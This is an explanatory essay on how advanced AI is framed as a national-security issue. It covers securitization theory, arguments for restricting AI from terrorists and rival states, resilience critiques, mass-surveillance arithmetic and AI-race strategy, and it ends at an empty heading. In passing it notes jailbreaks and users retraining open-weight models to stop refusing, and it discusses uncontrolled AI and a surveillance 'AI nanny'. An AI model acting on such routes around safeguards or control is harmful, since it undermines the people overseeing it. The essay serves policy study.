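# National-security framings of advanced AI and their policy consequences

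## What it means to treat AI as a national-security problem

Politicians, military planners and AI companies often describe advanced artificial intelligence as a matter of national security. This security framing presents AI as a threat to a nation's safety, which makes urgent or exceptional measures seem justified. The framing can include two separate claims. One is that powerful AI must be kept from dangerous actors, because it could help them make a biological weapon, say, or break into a power grid. The other is that a government needs powerful AI itself, to find and stop those same actors and to keep ahead of rival states. People often make both claims in one speech, and both can be true, but they support different policies. The first favours keeping the technology in few hands, and perhaps building it more slowly, while the second favours building it quickly and giving it to soldiers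 and intelligence analysts.

"Dangerous actor" can mean any person, group or state that seems likely to use a capability for serious harm, and the right policy depends heavily on which one is meant. A lone attacker with little training mostly lacks knowledge, so it makes sense for models to refuse certain questions and for DNA suppliers to check suspicious orders. Criminal groups want money and will use whatever tool is cheap, so account monitoring, police work and better-defended banks and hospitals probably matter more against them than limits on what a model may explain. A terrorist organisation has time and members, and can split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, which makes refusals less effective and intelligence work more important. A rival state has its own scientists and may train its own models. It wants advanced chips or a stolen copy of a finished model from abroad,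 and the usual responses are trade restrictions and protection against spies.

A measure aimed at one threat may also stop another. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of how American institutions talk about AI, gives the hypothetical example of the US government requiring companies to protect their best models from being copied by China. The motive is rivalry with China, but the same safeguards would also keep out terrorists and criminals.

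*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence planning, proposes another kind of adversary, an AI system outside human control. It argues that existing doctrine overlooks this adversary because it deals only with human opponents. Screening customers does nothing about this danger, which concerns what the technology might do, whoever owns it.

### What a government can restrict

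A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear. Training one takes enormous computation on specialised chips. Some rules therefore use a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the computation used in training or on the performance of a chip. Regulators can measure both before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

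Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but they are stored in a computer file that a thief can copy. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Most users never hold a model's weights. Under hosted access, the company keeps them on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can refuse a request, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model entirely. Refusals are imperfect because users find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards are meant to block.

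In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download and run them. Researchers can then inspect the model, and businesses can use it without depending on a supplier who might cut them off. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Export controls require government permission before a technology goes to a foreign country or person. They apply most visibly to chips and chipmaking machines, but they can also cover software and technical knowledge. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

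Security proposals for AI usually focus on securing computing hardware, protecting model weights and creating technical barriers to misuse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of writing that borrows from nuclear policy, describes proposals of this kind.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Governments treat terrorism as a national-security problem but leave road accidents to ordinary traffic law, even though road accidents kill many times more people. Securitization theory, which a group of researchers in Copenhagen began developing in the late 1980s, tries to explain the difference. Ole Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) was an influential early statement of the theory, and the standard version is a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They define securitization as the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue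 as a security threat that warrants measures outside normal politics.

The process starts when a speaker with some authority, such as a president, a general or a prominent scientist, presents something as a threat to the survival of something else. The thing said to need protection is the referent object, which is usually a state but may be a way of life or the whole of humanity. The speaker adds that time is short and the usual procedures are inadequate, and asks for an exceptional measure, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The theory calls this attempt a securitizing move. According to the 1998 book, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", a line that Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) quote in their review of the field, *‘Securitization’ revisited*.

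In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. In the theory's terms, the commission was the speaker, a Chinese lead in AI was the threat, the United States was the referent object, Congress was the audience and the proposed programme was the exceptional measure. By the theory's test, the report was a move whose success depended on what Congress did next.

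The theory is weakest on who counts as the audience and what counts as its agreement. Balzacq and colleagues find the original criteria vague, and they draw on the political scientist Paul Roe's work on Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair won the parliamentary vote he needed without the moral support of the public. For AI, the audience whose approval is required may be even smaller. Where a statute already lets an agency restrict exports, a handful of officials may be the only people who need convincing.

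Speakers also have an advantage over their listeners. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence, notes that security establishments can classify information and decide who takes part in strategic programmes. An outsider who doubts a warning may be unable to check it.

An issue can be securitized whether or not the threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no such stockpile. An audience can also remain unconvinced of a real danger. Showing that officials have securitized AI therefore does not show that they are wrong about it. Even if the threat is real, a particular emergency measure may be unnecessary or ineffective.

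Later researchers thought securitization theory paid too much attention to dramatic speeches. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objects that it focuses only on dominant speakers, the moment when they intervene and the naming of threats. Others studied the daily work of border guards, police and intelligence officers. On this view, a database or a form can make something a security matter without any speech. Balzacq and colleagues cite a study of airport waiting zones, where governments hold travellers under ordinary laws, and conclude that emergency measures are not a reliable sign of securitization.

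The same point applies to AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that the theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda but is much less helpful in explaining what institutions then do with it. Even a routine-looking application for a chip licence depends on somebody's decision about which buyers are dangerous, and that decision can stay in force for years after the speech that prompted it.

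### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Security language can frame an issue as a threat or as a risk. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) defines threats as direct causes of harm and risks as conditions that make harm possible. Framing an issue as a threat means identifying an enemy or an imminent danger and calling for defence against it, while framing it as a risk means considering what could go wrong and calling for precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, the issue has no special claim to priority, and people weigh it against other things they want.

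If a model can explain laboratory methods, such as how to grow cells or why an experiment keeps failing, the same explanation could help a student working on a vaccine or a person hoping to cause an epidemic.

An official who uses a threat-based framing says that a terrorist group is trying to use an AI model to make a weapon. The official asks for the model's immediate withdrawal and may keep the evidence secret. The security services take charge, and because the official presents the alternative as mass death, there is little discussion of the students who lose a useful tool.

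A risk-based framing of the same model focuses on how much the model raises the chance that anyone succeeds in causing harm, so it needs no named enemy. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better someone does at a harmful or dual-use task with AI than with the internet and other existing tools. The remedies would be tests before release, filters on the most hazardous topics, screening of DNA orders, and a permanent office to keep these measures up to date. Scientists and risk specialists do most of the work.

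In ordinary politics, an AI model is a product with benefits and drawbacks. Legislators hear from universities, drug companies and biosecurity experts, and they may accept a small added danger in exchange for faster medical research, tax the product, or leave it alone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that ordinary politics can produce even quite demanding rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on training and test results, and aircraft and drug makers have long had similar duties. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above some level of capability would probably need securitization first.

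The model has the same abilities in each case. What differs is who decides, how quickly, and which losses they may take into account.

Scholars disagree about whether framing an issue as a risk is a form of securitization. Corry holds that it is a separate kind of politics, with its own advantages and dangers. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) follows other researchers in placing risk and threat on one scale, with risk as the milder form of securitization. On the single-scale view, mandatory testing of AI models is already a step towards emergency powers, whereas on Corry's view a country could test models for decades without moving in that direction. Dutch flood defence suggests what such a long-lived system might look like. It is extensive, with its own law, its own commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year, but it is hardly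 a state of emergency.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based framing to threat-based framing, and want AI to eventually become a matter of ordinary politics. They argue that risk language acknowledges the danger without feeding a permanent sense of crisis, which leaves more room for international agreement. This is plausible, but their evidence is the wording of 25 texts, which cannot show which framing leads to better results. Risk language also has a drawback, because a threat may pass but there is always another possible harm to guard against. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that adding risks to security politics could spread security measures more widely than anyone originally wanted. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, which they read as leading to surveillance of the entire planet.

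### When the referent object is humanity

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the threatened party is larger than a state, usually humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). The best-known AI example is from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

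States readily see one another as threats, as Buzan and Wæver point out, but appeals on behalf of humanity have trouble finding an audience. There is no world government to persuade, so the great powers have to agree among themselves. The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose work Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rely on, concluded that earlier attempts mostly failed because rivalry led those powers to put national power ahead of common survival.

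The national and global framings are sometimes compatible. A state that fears biological terrorism may make its AI companies limit what their models can do in biology, which also makes people in every other country a little safer. Governments that distrust each other can share this fear, since none of them wants private groups to have biological weapons. The outlook is worse when governments fear each other, because each then has reason to develop AI quickly and put it to military use. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention a pre-emptive strike on a rival's data centres as an extreme possibility.

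Hobson and Corry doubt that treating humanity as the referent object, the thing to be protected, is as innocent as it sounds. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs and who may act for it. The two suspect that existing powers would make those decisions and present their own interests as everyone's. This is a reason to ask who would hold the new authority, but it does not bear on whether the danger is real.

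The United States announced broad controls on advanced chip exports to China on October 7, 2022. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the US-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style AI program in November 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the White House published its AI Action Plan that July. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, and at the start of December the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

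## The argument for keeping powerful AI from dangerous actors

The argument is older than today's AI models. Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems when he wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) for *Wired*. He noted that building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had mostly required large programmes. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would remove those obstacles. Someone with the right knowledge would not need a large plant or rare materials, and whatever they released might copy itself. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

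Joy worried especially about individuals. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign, and Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist. He did not expect defences to arrive in time, and feared that some defences would be as dangerous as the weapons. So he proposed relinquishment, in which societies would give up research they judged too dangerous, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He admitted that people would lose some privacy to compliance checks. He also thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build objects molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not happened.

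Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the worry a more exact form by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists learned this only after they had thought of the chain reaction. Bostrom considers what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Governments could have closed physics departments, but the secret would have leaked, or someone abroad would have rediscovered it. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out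 of hatred, for ransom, or to see what happened.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
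- The world has no dependable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

A more destructive technology can threaten civilization even if it is harder to use. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five who need a year to make one bulky nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive if such teams could do this. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be catastrophic. Bostrom leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist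 Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he questions whether technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance, which matters because Bostrom's remedy is much more surveillance and global government.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which quotes Joy at length. Fortune (2026) opened its report with Amodei's suggestion that powerful AI may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, steady habits and a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. AI could give the loner the ability to carry out such an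 attack. Amodei envisions a model guiding an average person through weeks or months of work and helping when a step goes wrong, much as technical support does.

One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that skilled people dominate the historical record because only they succeed at attacks that take skill, and that people with murderous motives and little skill commit school shootings instead. He may be right, but then past attacks are weak evidence of how many people would try something worse if it became easy.

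Amodei rejects Joy's idea of giving up whole fields of research and instead wants limits on what finished models will do. Such limits are more practical for hosted models, which their developers control, than for the technologies Joy feared, because no one can withdraw an idea once it is published.

The business site Quartz points out that Amodei is asking for restraints on a technology his own company is racing to sell. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside evidence, though it does not make his argument wrong. Outside evidence is particularly desirable since Amodei relies on Anthropic's own measurements when he writes that, by mid-2025, models had perhaps doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

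### Five premises

The argument depends on five claims:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of skill is the main thing that stops them.
3. AI can supply the missing skill.
4. Defences cannot keep up with the attacks that would follow.
5. Governments and companies can restrict access to the AI that matters.

All five claims are empirical, but the evidence for them varies in kind and quality. Researchers can test whether AI supplies skill by measuring how much it helps beginners. Whether defences will keep up has to be forecast, and the answer may differ between hospital computers and epidemics. Whether restriction works depends on how fast other developers catch up and how often safeguards fail. Even if all five claims hold, somebody still has to decide whether the attacks prevented are worth what honest users lose, which experiments can't settle.

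The little evidence on motive and skill comes mainly from history. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Very few people with the skill want to use it this way. That is reassuring about biologists, but if Amodei is right that training selects for stable people with a lot to lose, it is much weaker evidence about everyone else.

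Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best evidence that a lack of skill can hold back a group that wants to kill many people. At least one member had trained in virology, but the cult's attempts to produce anthrax and Ebola failed. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. According to Transformer, it could have killed hundreds or even thousands if it had turned the liquid into an aerosol, as it first planned. But Aum is only one case, and better advice might not have fixed everything that went wrong.

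Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that attackers may not want what AI offers them, though he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at a chosen enemy, and takes months of patience. It also does not fit many violent people's military fantasies. He answers that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers plan for a long time, and that a single case would be enough. He still thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become widely possible.

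### Counting attackers

A simple formula shows how the premises about motive, skill and AI combine:

expected attacks = people with access × share with intent × chance of success

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 million people have access to a capable model, one in ten million of them attempts a mass-casualty attack each year, and 1% of attempts succeed. That gives ten attempts a year and an average of one successful attack every ten years. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success in a decade is about 63%. If AI triples each attempt's chance of success, the ten-year chance rises to about 95%.

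Bostrom uses the same reasoning when he appeals to the law of large numbers. A large enough population will probably contain someone who would choose any given act, however strange or self-defeating. But the chance of an attack depends heavily on what share of people would attempt one, which nobody knows. If only one person in a billion would, the chance of an attack in a decade falls from 63% to 1%.

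The chance of success must be estimated for people who intend harm, since it may be very different from the average user's. A model that helps beginners correct their mistakes could change the result a great deal, while one that makes trained virologists faster might hardly change it. Restrictions on access help only if they stop or discourage people who would do harm. A rule that shuts out 90 million honest users and no attackers prevents no harm, because the share of users with harmful intent rises as the number of users falls.

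Amodei notes that murderers copy one another. He cites the prevalence of serial killing in the 1970s and 1980s and the later rise in mass shootings, a change that no new technology explains. One successful biological attack could increase the number of people who want to try another.

### Chains of steps

Abi Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker has to get many things right in sequence, from finding materials to growing, stabilising, testing and releasing an organism. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds 0.5⁷ of the time, or about 0.8%. AI helps a lot with research and planning, she argues, but most of the other steps depend on practical skill and working equipment, and a secret laboratory cannot easily call a repair technician when a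 machine breaks.

The multiplication is correct, but it also shows how much small improvements matter. If the chance of success at each step rises from 50% to 70%, the plan succeeds 0.7⁷ of the time, or about 8%, which is ten times as often. The last column of the table assumes ten attempts a year.

| Chance at each step | Chance the whole plan succeeds | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
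| All seven at 50% | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| Two at 70%, five at 50% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| All seven at 70% | 8.2% | 0.82 |
| Six at 70%, one at 10% | 1.2% | 0.12 |

In the second row, AI helps with only two steps. The attacker's chance of success nearly doubles, which is close to the lower end of Amodei's estimate, but the plan still fails more than 98% of the time. Amodei and Olvera could therefore both be right about the same model, because Amodei is describing the increase in the chance of success and Olvera is describing the chance itself, and a government needs to know both.

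The arithmetic assumes one try at each step. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, the chance of success at each step rises from 50% to 75%, and the plan succeeds about 13% of the time. This is why Amodei worries more about help with troubleshooting than about facts. But each retry uses time and materials and gives the police another chance to notice.

The last row shows that a defender can remove most of the gain from AI on six steps by keeping the seventh difficult, perhaps by having DNA suppliers check their orders. A single bottleneck could protect people whether or not the attackers use AI. But Olvera's division between planning, where AI helps, and physical work, where it mostly does not, is less reassuring than it sounds, because Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin and then failed to work out how to release it effectively, which was partly a planning problem.

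### Restricting chips, weights and answers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turns the argument into policy proposals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose deterring great powers mainly by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call "rogue actors", may not respond to threats, so for them the paper proposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain a capability.

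"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes tracking the location of every advanced AI chip. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and owners would report resales. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips there against the records. Features built into the chips could also help with enforcement. By timing signals from several known places, a chip could estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut down if it was in the wrong country. It might also stop working unless it regularly received a new digital authorisation. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

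For model weights, they want security that can stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle. Companies would give fewer staff access to the weights, and governments would help vet recruits and warn the companies about hackers. The three also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The remaining safeguards apply to models the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check questions and answers. Identity checks would let a working virologist ask things that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause serious harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes too quickly for most agencies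 to follow.

Some of these measures are more useful against terrorists than others. Amodei's loner needs only an account or one copy of a downloadable model, not a warehouse full of chips. Chip tracking does more against a pariah state that wants to train its own model or run thousands of copies of a stolen one. If the concern is a small group with a biological weapon, safeguards on hosted models and decisions about publishing weights probably matter more.

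The three authors would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, they would limit it when the harm could grow into a catastrophe, and they consider limits debatable when the harm stays local.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that policymakers should reject nonproliferation and pursue resilience instead, which means strengthening defences on the assumption that powerful AI will spread.

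Critics of such restrictions also argue that harmful requests to a model often look the same as legitimate ones. A criminal who wants to trick an office worker might ask for a summary of someone's public profile and then for a persuasive email. Marketing staff ask for the same things. Refusing these requests would annoy thousands of honest customers, while granting them would sometimes help a thief. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better because they act where the attack arrives. Restrictions can also weaken defenders, who use AI to find flaws in their own software. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source programs. If model developers block such work, defenders lose these tools, while determined attackers can still train their own.

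In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and that rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict downloadable models, then hosted ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, leaving a country that had neglected its other defences badly exposed.

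This argument is strongest for cybersecurity. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders use them routinely. Even there, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had an advantage for a period in the early internet and may have one again with AI, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why some such targets are slow to fix. A flaw in a frequently updated web browser can be fixed soon after someone finds it, but a water plant may run software whose maker went out of business, or be unable to stop for repairs, so a flaw there can remain for years.

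The resilience view is harder to defend for biological threats. A pathogen spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment need large numbers of people to act together quickly. A single release can start an epidemic, while a company can survive a few fraudulent emails that get past its filter. Amodei therefore expects prevention to remain the main protection for now, although he also supports work on vaccines and cleaner indoor air.

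Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene before any pathogen is released, by screening DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. This is sensible, but it also restricts access, to materials instead of models. Amodei wants mandatory screening too, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He wants screening in addition to safeguards on models, so the disagreement on biology is about whether models need safeguards too.

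The value of a delay depends on how much harm an attack would do. If AI raises expected attacks from 0.08 to 0.82 a year, as in the table, keeping the capability scarce for six months would prevent about 0.37 attacks on average. That reduction may not justify a large system of controls if a typical attack shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. But if an attack could kill a million people, even a short delay is very valuable, especially if governments use the time to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early testing of models could give defenders useful time, and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

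People who disagree about how unusual AI is may still agree on policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view of the technology but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks would be dangerous.

### Terrorists and rival states

The five premises describe people who lack skill and would use a weapon if they had one. Most of the premises do not hold for China, because it has its own scientists and its government presumably does not want to start a pandemic that would also kill its own citizens. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but he considers bioterrorism a possible exception because dictatorships fear it too.

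Amodei makes a separate case for refusing to sell advanced chips to China, based on what a powerful state could do with AI, such as total surveillance of its own people or an army of autonomous drones. He worries that small groups will use AI to cause destruction and that large states will use it to seek power. Bostrom similarly distinguishes technologies that let almost anyone cause a disaster from those that give powerful actors a reason to cause one. The danger from powerful states might justify chip controls, but evidence about lone attackers would not show that it does.

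Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish in principle between the threat from rival states and the threat from terrorists and small pariah states. They think it implausible that companies could protect their models from a superpower's spies, and they fear public release of a dangerous model more than theft by a rival state. They also hope that China will track its own chips, since it has the same interest in keeping them from terrorists. Yet their example of the smuggling that licences should prevent is a facility in Singapore that secretly sends chips to China, rather than to the terrorists and small pariah states they say they want to stop.

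If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a capable model, a terrorist group can use it, so slowing Chinese developers might delay terrorists' access to such models. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that export controls cause much delay, because the most capable publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. The risk of terrorist use is also a reason to seek an agreement with China not to publish the most dangerous models, but such an agreement would be harder to reach if Beijing believed the real aim was to hold China back.

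## The argument for using advanced AI to stop dangerous actors

Limits on access will not stop every attacker, and they do little against a state that trains its own models. Proponents of the security framing therefore make a second claim, that a government itself needs the most powerful AI.

Supporters of this claim worry about different actors. Bostrom is concerned mostly with individuals and small groups, and mainly proposes monitoring them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about China and wants the United States to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any such attempt, and want to base a system of deterrence on that threat.

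### Watching everyone

Bostrom fears that some future technology will let almost anyone destroy a city, and he considers less intrusive remedies before turning to surveillance. Governments could speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, for example by funding disease monitoring while discouraging easier ways to enrich uranium. This would give them more time to prepare, but it fails if attack remains easier than defence.

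Reducing the number of people who want to commit mass murder would help little. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, so halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the total has about a 7.5% chance of changing the outcome. Bostrom roughly estimates a 5% or 10% reduction in risk.

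He is left with two general remedies: preventive policing that can intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict.

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes suspicious ones to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. He also mentions a milder version in which only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear the tags.

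Policing at home is not enough if another country refuses to do it, since an engineered plague released there could spread everywhere. Bostrom compares a state that refuses, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Global governance would address this problem and also the danger of two states that would each gain by striking first, which domestic surveillance cannot address. For his hypothesis, one superpower able to impose rules on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, without a world parliament.

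Bostrom does not claim that these remedies would do more good than harm. Monitoring could protect a despot from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority punish unusual ways of living. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might last indefinitely, because no other country would be left as an example of a better way. Yet a monitoring system takes years to build, and warning of an attack might come only days or hours ahead. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who wanted to use it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone sees a recording, and leaves open how well that would work.

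The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* presented such a nanny as an option worth serious study. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves too quickly for people to follow. The nanny would be an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and command of a large force of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its mission. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing things that most people would oppose. It would also have to hand over power within 200 years.

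The nanny would not need Bostrom's officers, who might be corrupt or cruel. But if its designers got its goals slightly wrong, perhaps nobody could correct the mistake. Building an AI that reliably kept such promises for two centuries would also require solving much of the problem that the nanny is meant to give humanity time to solve.

### False alarms

Because very few people plan attacks, an AI system that monitors a whole population can raise far more false alarms than true ones, even if it is highly accurate. Suppose a government monitors 300 million people, of whom 300 are planning a mass-casualty attack, with a system that detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The system would raise about 297 true alarms and 300,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

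Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government that jailed everyone this system flagged would jail a thousand innocent people for each plotter. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.01% to reach Bostrom's ratio.

But an alarm does not have to lead to an arrest. Suppose investigators review every case twice, and each review keeps 95% of the plotters under suspicion and clears 99% of the innocent people.

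| Stage | Plotters under suspicion | Innocent people under suspicion | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 297 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| After one investigation | 282 | 3,000 | 9% |
| After two investigations | 268 | 30 | 90% |

At ten hours a case, the first round would take about three million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,700 investigators. A large country could afford that, and AI could probably do some of the work. False alarms are therefore not a decisive objection to mass monitoring, provided officials investigate quietly before they detain anyone. However, the extra checks let more plotters escape, 32 of the 300 in total, and in Bostrom's worst case a single plotter is enough to cause a catastrophe.

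These figures are also optimistic because they assume that investigators' mistakes are independent of the system's. If the system flags a chemistry teacher for buying unusual supplies, an investigator who sees the same receipts may well make the same mistake. If the 0.1% error rate is per day rather than per year, the government gets 300,000 false alarms every day.

Narrower monitoring wastes less effort. Suppose 30 of the 300 plotters are among the 300,000 people who work with dangerous pathogens or order synthetic DNA. Watching only that group produces about 30 true alarms and 300 false ones, a far better ratio, but leaves the other 270 plotters unwatched. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures such as background checks on laboratory staff and stricter checks on biotech customers.

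The same arithmetic makes abuse easier than counterterrorism. Suppose a government uses the system, with the same error rates, to look for three million supporters of an opposition party instead of 300 plotters. It would raise about 2.97 million true alarms and 297,000 false ones, so roughly nine in ten would be correct. A system that is nearly useless for finding terrorists without further investigation could be very good at finding dissidents. Legal limits on who may search the data, and for what, therefore matter at least as much as the AI's accuracy.

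### A lead over rivals

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems will take over AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote his prediction that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He also expects such rapid progress to bring new weapons of mass destruction.

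The purpose of the lead is to gain time. A country one or two years ahead could spend six months making sure its AI is safe, or use its AI to develop defences against a newly invented weapon. A country only a month or two ahead could do neither without risking its lead. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Aschenbrenner would then have Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei has similarly called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

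A lead in AI would give useful time for developing vaccines and repairing old software, both of which are slow, but only if the lead is long enough. Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals can match the best models within months. The leader must also be willing to use its lead to slow down for safety. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort had failed, and later worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when it was ahead. Officials who have persuaded themselves that national survival depends on staying ahead may find it very hard to slow down.

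Rendall and colleagues doubt other parts of the plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to frighten the Chinese government into accepting American terms, or disarm and overthrow it without intolerable losses. The US government would also have to care about safety once it had won, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

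### Deterrence by sabotage

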